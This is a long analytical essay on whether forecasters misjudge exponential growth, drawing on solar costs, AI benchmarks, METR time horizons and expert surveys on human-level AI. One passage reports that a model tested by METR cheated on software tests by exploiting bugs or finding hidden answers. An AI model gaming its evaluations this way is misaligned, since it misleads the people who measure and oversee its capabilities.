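After 20 years, the top of the range is more than 20 times the bottom. Even a forecaster who compounds correctly and has two decades of good data cannot say whether the technology's cost will fall by a third or nearly to zero. Farmer and Lafond's full method makes the range even wider because it allows a shock in one year to carry over into the next. They tested it on 53 technologies by making forecasts from many points in the past, and the errors were about as large as the formula predicted.

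### Technologies that arrived late or stalled

The same paper gives reasons not to treat solar as typical. Coal's price after inflation has shown no lasting downward trend in 150 years, and nuclear power has tended to become more expensive. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving, so their good results apply to technologies that already have a trend to extend.

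Forecasters have often overestimated technologies that had no such trend, or whose trend broke. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, and no power station yet runs on fusion. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has done so since. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but by spring 2025 it was giving only about 250,000 paid rides a week across a handful of US cities. Participants in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture.

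Driverless cars may yet follow Amara's law, with disappointment first and rapid growth later. Fusion and supersonic travel have so far shown only the disappointment, over periods long enough to count as the long run.

Some of these overestimates came from people who expected too much compound growth. A 1967 forecast quoted by Open Philanthropy projected that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that it must refer to nuclear power alone. The projection required growth of 16.6% a year for 30 years. In 2000 the Community's six founding members had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. That was fast growth, at 11% a year, but it reached only a quarter of the forecast.

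People remember the exponential trends that continued despite sceptics' doubts, and forget the trends that broke as sceptics expected. If 100 technologies each grow by 30% a year, with a 5% chance every year of stalling for good, about 36 will still be growing after 20 years, and each of those will be 190 times its original size. A forecaster who knew all the odds would give a median forecast of about 30 times for each technology, because about half of them stall after 13 or fewer years of growth. That forecast is more than six times too low for the 36 survivors. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that the forecaster didn't understand exponential growth, although no better median forecast was possible.

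The number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially for decades after Moore's prediction. Processor clock speeds also rose exponentially until the mid-2000s, but then levelled off at a few gigahertz, and forecasts that assumed they would keep rising are rarely quoted now.

### Missed compounding or wrong assumptions?

Forecasters may have underestimated solar capacity because they extrapolated in a straight line or because they expected too low a growth rate, and the numbers fit both explanations equally well. Capacity grew by 34% a year from 2009 to 2024. A forecaster who knew this rate in 2009 but added 34% of the original 23 GW every year would have predicted 140 GW for 2024. One who compounded correctly but expected the 12% a year implied by the IEA's projection would have predicted 124 GW. Both predictions are more than 90% below the actual capacity.

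The cost projections help to distinguish straight-line thinking from cautious assumptions about the rate of change, because straight-line thinking makes people overestimate a decline. Someone who subtracted 15% of the 2010 cost every year would have expected free solar power by 2017. The 2,905 projections instead underestimated the decline, and they came from computer models that compound correctly. Way and colleagues attribute the pessimism to limits that modellers imposed, such as a floor on costs and a ceiling on how fast installations could grow. Modellers may have found a low ceiling reasonable because they failed to imagine compounding growth, but the published projections contain no direct evidence of that.

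Incentives could explain errors in both directions. A company raising money for robotaxis gains from predicting an early launch, while an official agency may face more criticism for predicting a boom that does not happen than for missing one that does. This fits the overly optimistic forecasts for driverless cars and the overly low ones for solar power, although none of the retrospective studies measured their forecasters' incentives. Vague questions do not favour either direction by themselves, but they let later readers choose whether to call a forecast too high or too low, depending on their argument.

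Failure to account for compounding therefore explains the record less well than wrong assumptions about how fast a technology will improve and for how long. It cannot explain why many technologies came late or never came, and it predicts the opposite of the error forecasters made about solar costs. It may matter more when people forecast by intuition instead of using a model. The large studies do not show the shift from overestimation in the short run to underestimation in the long run that Amara's law describes, and the examples usually offered for the law come from the minority of technologies that kept growing.

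## Have forecasters underestimated measured AI progress?

Wrong assumptions about the rate of improvement explain most old technology forecasts better than a failure to account for compounding does, but that failure is the popular diagnosis in debates about AI. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that people who doubt AI will soon transform the economy show exponential growth bias, as did commentators who saw no cause for alarm in early 2020 because only 300 people outside China had caught COVID-19. It notes that the length of the longest task AI systems can complete has doubled every seven months for several years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms have each more than tripled every year.

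The post presents no evidence about how individual sceptics reason, and it makes an error that shows how sensitive compound growth is to the doubling time. It treats a doubling every seven months as two doublings a year and concludes that task length will grow a millionfold in a decade. That would require a doubling every six months. At seven months, the growth is about 145,000-fold, so rounding by one month makes the answer about seven times too high.

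If growth bias distorts AI forecasts, the forecasts should fall below a simple continuation of the trend, and by more at longer horizons. The error should almost vanish over a single period, because nothing has compounded yet. It should also appear only where something grows exponentially, which rules out most benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score is usually a percentage, and a score of 7% can double only three times without passing 100%. Task length, revenue and training cost have no such ceiling, so they are better tests for growth bias.

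### The benchmark surprises of 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores AI models would reach by June 2022 on two hard benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH contains problems from contests for the best high school mathematicians in the United States, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects.

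| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% | 12.7% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Steinhardt expected even slower progress on MATH than they did.

Forecasters would also have predicted too low a MATH score if they had extended the existing trend. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark in January 2021, reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would require better algorithms if the trend continued. The forecasters expected the score nearly to double within a year, but it rose sevenfold because the trend did not continue.

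Steinhardt's next forecasts were much better. In mid-2022 he gave probability distributions for the July 2023 scores. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two results can't show that he was well calibrated, but he no longer missed badly in one direction. He probably improved by revising his view of how fast the field was moving, since his grasp of exponentials is unlikely to have changed in a year.

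### Milestones in the expert surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with events up to 2023. By his count, six of the dates were too early and six were too late.

Planned Obsolescence notes that AI advanced faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, but more slowly in game playing and robotics. If they had generally failed to grasp exponential growth, they should have underestimated progress in all of these fields.

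An updated count may no longer show an even split. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In 2016, the researchers had not expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, until 2051.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 740 researchers, most of them new. By Alexander's count in 2023, nine milestones had happened earlier than the median forecast and none had happened later. The direction of these errors is no evidence of bias, because the earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late by 2023.

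The size of the errors is better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Five milestones came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Some of the other missed forecasts were for milestones AI had already reached, so bad compounding cannot explain them. The program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median forecast for AI to play that well was 2027. AI had reached two more milestones in 2021, and the researchers expected both in 2025. Some researchers may not have known about these results, or they may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do.

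Alexander suggests that people pick a delay that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, whatever the year. Someone who always allows six years will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same delay. Forecasting a fixed delay can look accurate for years and then fail suddenly when a milestone is only months away.

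### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants forecast threats to humanity and related short-term trends, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in a 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

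Four of the results concerned AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
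| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI, though one unlikely result alone would have meant little. The four outcomes were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they could only happen together, the chance could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

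The same people overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The International Energy Agency had put the amount at roughly 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, so these forecasters were able to imagine rapid growth, with the superforecasters expecting about a 32-fold increase in two years.

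Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, well above the median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Straight-line thinking leads people to overestimate how far costs will fall, but it could explain only a little of this error. For example, someone who expected a price of $7.50 to fall by 20% a year would predict $4.50 after two years if they subtracted the same amount each year, and $4.80 if they compounded the decline.

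Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule.

That result does not prove that a trend line would have predicted the AI outcomes. The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A first gold medal also has no past rate of change for a trend line to extend.

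One XPT question did concern an exponentially growing quantity, the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2030. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups predicted only about $100–180 million. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, though his figure may cover more than the final run. OpenAI trained GPT-4 before the tournament ended but released it afterward, so participants may have based their forecasts on too low an estimate of current costs.

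When the Effective Altruism Forum republished the Planned Obsolescence post, a commenter cited the full XPT report to point out that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion. Their first estimates were therefore more accurate, and persuasion contributed to the error.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast AI's progress over the following year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. The respondents generally expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

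The benchmarks covered machine-learning research (RE-Bench), repairing Python programs (SWE-bench Verified), cybersecurity contests (Cybench), everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. The last column gives the share of 80% ranges that contained the result, which should be about 80% if respondents judged their uncertainty well.

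| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
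| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Respondents were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. (The OSWorld range figure may predate Epoch's correction of the result from 66.3%.)

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. During the survey period, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The Epoch analyst, who in May 2025 had expected a score clearly above 50%, overshot by more.

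Some respondents forecasting Cybench scores argued that the problems were hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend, which is consistent with growth bias. Others wrongly expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a system that does well on Cybench might also help criminals break into computers.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of an increase from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act on its own, and both increases happened. They gave only a 30% chance of an increase from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that happened too. Epoch attributes this low forecast mainly to doubts that a model could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The fourth question, on persuasion, had a median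 forecast of 40% but no result, because OpenAI dropped the category.

Respondents underestimated revenue the most, and it is the survey's clearest case of exponential growth. But the forecast covered only one year, and many respondents reasoned in yearly multiples, such as a doubling or tripling, which involves no compounding over a single year.

Two other mistakes explain the revenue error. The starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and Epoch puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Respondents also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold. If they had applied their multiple to the correct starting figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion. In proportional terms, each mistake accounts for about half of the error.

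The AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, with forecasts that run to 31 December. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, found within weeks that one of her 2026 forecasts was too low. That forecast was of the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### Time horizons in 2026

METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of software tasks. It then fits a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these figures describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an AI system can work alone.

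A forecaster who compounds explicitly can still choose too low a rate. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the best 50% horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She had forecast 24 hours, but a month later she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

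The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the 80% horizon from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best system then had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public.

From 20 April to the end of the year is 8.4 months. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will reach

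1.5 × 2^(8.4/d) hours

The experts' 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of 7.1 months, the superforecasters' 3.5 hours implies 6.9 months, and the public's 3 hours implies 8.4 months. The table shows the results of extending the trend by several methods.

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 10.9 hours |
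| Straight line, repeating the latest gain on the 4-month trend | 3.1 hours |

Each of these doubling times has some support. Seven months was METR's original estimate for the period since 2019, and four months is a common estimate of the recent pace. When METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks in January, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. That estimate is for 50% horizons, but METR considers the 80% trend very similar.

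The LEAP medians therefore have two simple explanations. Panelists may have compounded correctly from the older, better-known trend, or they may have extended the recent trend in a roughly straight line. The two methods give almost the same answer over eight months, so we can't tell from the medians which one panelists used.

On a longer-range question, the median forecasts were all later than doubling times of four to seven months imply. The institute asked when an AI system would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. From 1.5 hours in April 2026, the task length would reach eight hours by February 2027 if it doubled every four months, and by September 2027 if it doubled every seven.

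Experts expected even slower progress than a straight line through their own short-term forecast. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 8.4 months adds about 14 minutes a month. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2028, well before the experts' median year of 2030. The same calculation gives July 2028 for superforecasters, which matches their median year, and April 2029 for the public, eight years before theirs. A straight-line projection could therefore explain the superforecasters' answer. Either the other two groups expected progress to slow sharply, or their two answers are inconsistent. Because the median on each question can come from a different person, each individual's forecasts may still be consistent.

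On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months away, and was within 18 minutes of the experts' median and 24 minutes of the superforecasters'.

The question closes on 31 December 2026, and the result depends partly on which models METR measures. By mid-August, METR had added no later model to its chart, and it warns that the chart does not cover every capable model. If Mythos Preview still held the record at the end of the year, the experts' and superforecasters' medians would be slightly too high.

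Indirect estimates suggest that newer models have gone much further. Some analysts convert a model's score on Epoch's general index of AI capability into a time horizon. By this method, comparisons in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* imply 80% horizons of about six to nine hours for recent OpenAI and Google models. That would be close to or above the four-month trend and roughly twice the LEAP medians, but these figures don't come from running the models on METR's tasks.

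METR has also had trouble measuring the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, which would be 15 months of growth if horizons doubled every four months. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may have been a statistical artefact.

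In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited bugs in the tests or found hidden answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The shortage of long tasks affects the LEAP question less because 80% horizons are shorter, but cheating can distort those too.

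On 20 November, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examines public models' abilities in AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

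### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast that exceeded METR's measurements comes from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. A commenter there doubted that the horizon could grow almost tenfold in the remaining months. More than four months after the end of 2025, Mythos Preview was still almost an hour short of the four-hour forecast.

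Another commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75% at the end of August 2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. By Epoch's count, it was still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

The curve for time horizons was superexponential, so each doubling took less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and the curve becomes infinite after 40 months. Assuming even slight acceleration therefore affects a forecast more than any ordinary error in compounding, and here it made the forecast too high.

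AI 2027 may also have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is substantially speeding up research at the company. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. He considers this several months ahead of AI 2027, and notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

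This is weaker evidence of underestimation than a scored benchmark. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) nevertheless calls the METR report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of more urgent warnings. One of these is from Kokotajlo, who again expects an explosion in AI capabilities in 2027.

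Naam argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In internal company data, he finds that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. The horizons estimated from capability scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Part of that gap comes from the definition of task length. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Company tasks are also messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. A forecast can therefore be right about METR's benchmark and wrong about research at OpenAI, and whoever scores it has to decide which one the forecaster meant.

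### Growth bias, caution, unfamiliarity or doubt?

A low forecast does not reveal the reason for it. Suppose a LEAP panelist calculates compound growth perfectly and gives a 40% chance that the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months and a 60% chance that it slows to doubling every seven. Their median for the end of 2026 is 3.4 hours, the same as the experts', although their average is 4.6 hours. This panelist is cautious about the trend but would not be shocked if it continued and the horizon reached 6.4 hours.

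Cautious forecasters should therefore give a wide range of possible outcomes, but some of those who missed badly gave narrow ranges. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and only 57.7% of the 80% ranges for revenue in the AI Digest survey contained the true figure. Growth bias could have caused this overconfidence, but so could ignorance of how fast the field was moving.

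There is clearer evidence that unfamiliarity with AI affected forecasts. Researchers predicted that AI would achieve a certain poker victory in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019, and respondents to the AI Digest survey worked from outdated revenue figures. In the XPT, domain experts gave the AI outcomes two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. This is more likely because the experts knew more about AI than because they were better at judging compounding growth.

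Other sceptics understand the trend but doubt what it measures, so explaining compound growth to them would not answer their objection. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania replies to a critic who cites exponential growth in METR's time horizons and other measures. He prefers market indicators and points to Naam's argument that such graphs can mislead. Even *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that progress may level off, and that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID-19.

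No published study appears to have measured both people's exponential growth bias and their forecasts of AI progress, so it is not known whether people with a stronger bias expect less progress. A correlation alone would not show that the bias lowers forecasts, because people who know more mathematics may also know more about AI.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by varying how a question states the growth rate. In Levy and Tasoff's model, a biased person's error depends on the unit of time. Suppose researchers tell people that the 80% horizon is 1.5 hours and that its growth will stay steady for 8.4 months. They could describe the same growth as 19% a month, a doubling every four months, or 700% a year. The correct answer is always 6.4 hours, but someone who thinks in straight lines would predict 3.9, 4.7 and 8.9 hours respectively. The researchers could then ask what people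 actually expect to happen, again varying only the description of past growth. People who merely doubt that the trend will last should give the same forecast whichever description they read.

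## Do these errors distort forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive?

Forecasts of human-level AI usually give a date instead of a quantity. To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster works out how many doublings separate the present level from the target and multiplies by the doubling time:

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

Suppose an AI system's time horizon has just doubled from 8 to 16 hours in four months, and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is 125 times the present level, or just under seven doublings away. The horizon will reach the target in 28 months if it keeps doubling every four months, and in 49 months if each doubling takes seven. Someone who extends the latest gain in a straight line will add two hours a month and expect to wait 83 years.

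Continued doubling and straight-line growth differ much less at short range. After another four months, doubling gives 32 hours and the straight line gives 24. A forecaster with strong growth bias can therefore forecast the next few months reasonably well and still be decades off on when human-level AI will arrive.

An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the target. If the doubling time is four months, doubling the target to 4,000 hours adds only four months. Lengthening the doubling time to seven months adds as much delay as raising the target to about 75,000 hours, which is most of a working life. Someone who extrapolates linearly would instead expect doubling the target to double the wait. Forecasters may therefore disagree about dates because of how they extrapolate as well as what they expect.

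Some published forecasts come from calculations of this kind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

The formula works with a vague target only if the target lies on the scale the forecaster is extending. No task length on METR's scale amounts to human-level AI, and people dispute what would count. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a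 cloud on a mountainside, where climbing hikers cannot say when they entered the cloud but will all agree later that they are above it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, which collected the milestone forecasts of 2016 and 2022, has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts asked respondents to consider what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

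AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the team found people to contact.

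The table shows when the combined forecast in each survey reaches 50%.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 survey put HLMI at 2061, so the forecast date barely changed for six years and then moved 18 years earlier in just over two years.

### Asking for a year or a probability

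AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two forms of the question about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The two groups should hold the same beliefs on average, so their answers should fit the same curve of probability over time.

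In 2023, survey respondents who were asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by fixed years gave later forecasts than those asked when it would reach fixed probabilities. The fixed-years group's combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group's after 17. The unprocessed answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) show the same disagreement. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years.

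The same thing happened with single occupations. One group was asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, and the median answer was 50%. In the other group, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

Temporal scope insensitivity could in principle explain the later dates in the fixed-years group, since probabilities that rise too slowly take too long to reach 50%. The table uses Adamczewski's figures to compare the group's average answers with the probabilities that a constant hazard would give if it matched their ten-year answer. The last period was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL.

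| Period | HLMI, average answer | HLMI, constant hazard | FAOL, average answer | FAOL, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 33.3% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| 40 or 50 years | 54.6% | 55.4% | 24.7% | 26.7% |

The averages rise almost exactly as they would under a constant hazard. Averages over people who disagree tend to level off, as they did for nuclear war, so at least some respondents must have raised their own probabilities faster than a constant hazard implies. The median answers for HLMI also rise faster, from 10% to 30% to 50%, whereas compounding from 10% would give 19% and then 34%. Scope insensitivity is therefore a poor explanation for the late dates.

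The fixed-probabilities question may instead lead forecasters to give earlier dates. Asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will do so within a period worth naming, whereas the fixed-years question lets a sceptic answer 0% for all three years. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

### Tasks and occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet respondents put FAOL decades later in every survey.

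The effect was already large in 2016, when AI Impacts asked some researchers about several particular occupations and then about all occupations. Their median probability of full automation within 20 years was 0.01%. Researchers who were asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median of 10%.

Before answering the FAOL question in 2023, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. That exercise makes it hard to forget that full automation includes the most difficult case. The HLMI question's "every task" is just as demanding, but respondents may think of a typical task instead. People in the experiments on repeated risk overestimated the chance that several events would all happen, and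 the same mistake here would make the HLMI date too early. However, the size of the gap between the two dates does not show which one is wrong.

Differences in wording could explain part of the gap, because only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. By Adamczewski's figures, the combined FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast has already passed 50%. For the wording to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to be very pessimistic about disruption, expecting it to prevent at least three in five of the cases in which machines would otherwise have reached human level by then.

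Respondents may also have misread the FAOL question as being about adoption, despite the instruction, as Grace and colleagues suggest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, makes this mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The public mostly hears the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date for either event. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and the seventh gave both. He prefers to pool the answers to the two questions and take the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from choosing whichever date suits them, but it also combines answers that cannot both be right.

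### What the dates imply about the hazard

When a forecaster gives the dates by which an event has a 10% and a 50% chance of having happened, the spacing between them shows how the forecaster thinks the probability accumulates. If the hazard (the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already) is constant, the time until the cumulative probability reaches P is proportional to −log(1 − P). The 50% date is then 6.6 times as far away as the 10% date.

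Steady progress towards a known threshold looks different. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the time horizon will grow exponentially to 2,000 hours but unsure how fast. They give a 10% chance that the doubling time will be four months or less, a 50% chance of seven or less, and a 90% chance of 12 or less. Their 10%, 50% and 90% dates are then 28, 49 and 84 months away, so the 50% date is only 1.75 times as far off as the 10% date. The hazard is close to zero at first, because no plausible trend reaches the threshold within a year, and it rises steeply as the threshold approaches.

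*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey of several groups of experts, who could choose any year from 2012 onwards. Their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, under a somewhat looser definition, were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The waits in the table start from 2012 for this survey and from 2023 for the AI Impacts survey.

| Forecast | Wait until 10% | Wait until 50% | Ratio |
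|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | any | any | 6.6 |
| HLMI in 2023, combined forecast | 4 years | 24 years | 6.0 |
| FAOL in 2023, combined forecast | 14 years | 93 years | 6.6 |
| HLMI in 2023, median answers | 5 years | 20 years | 4.0 |
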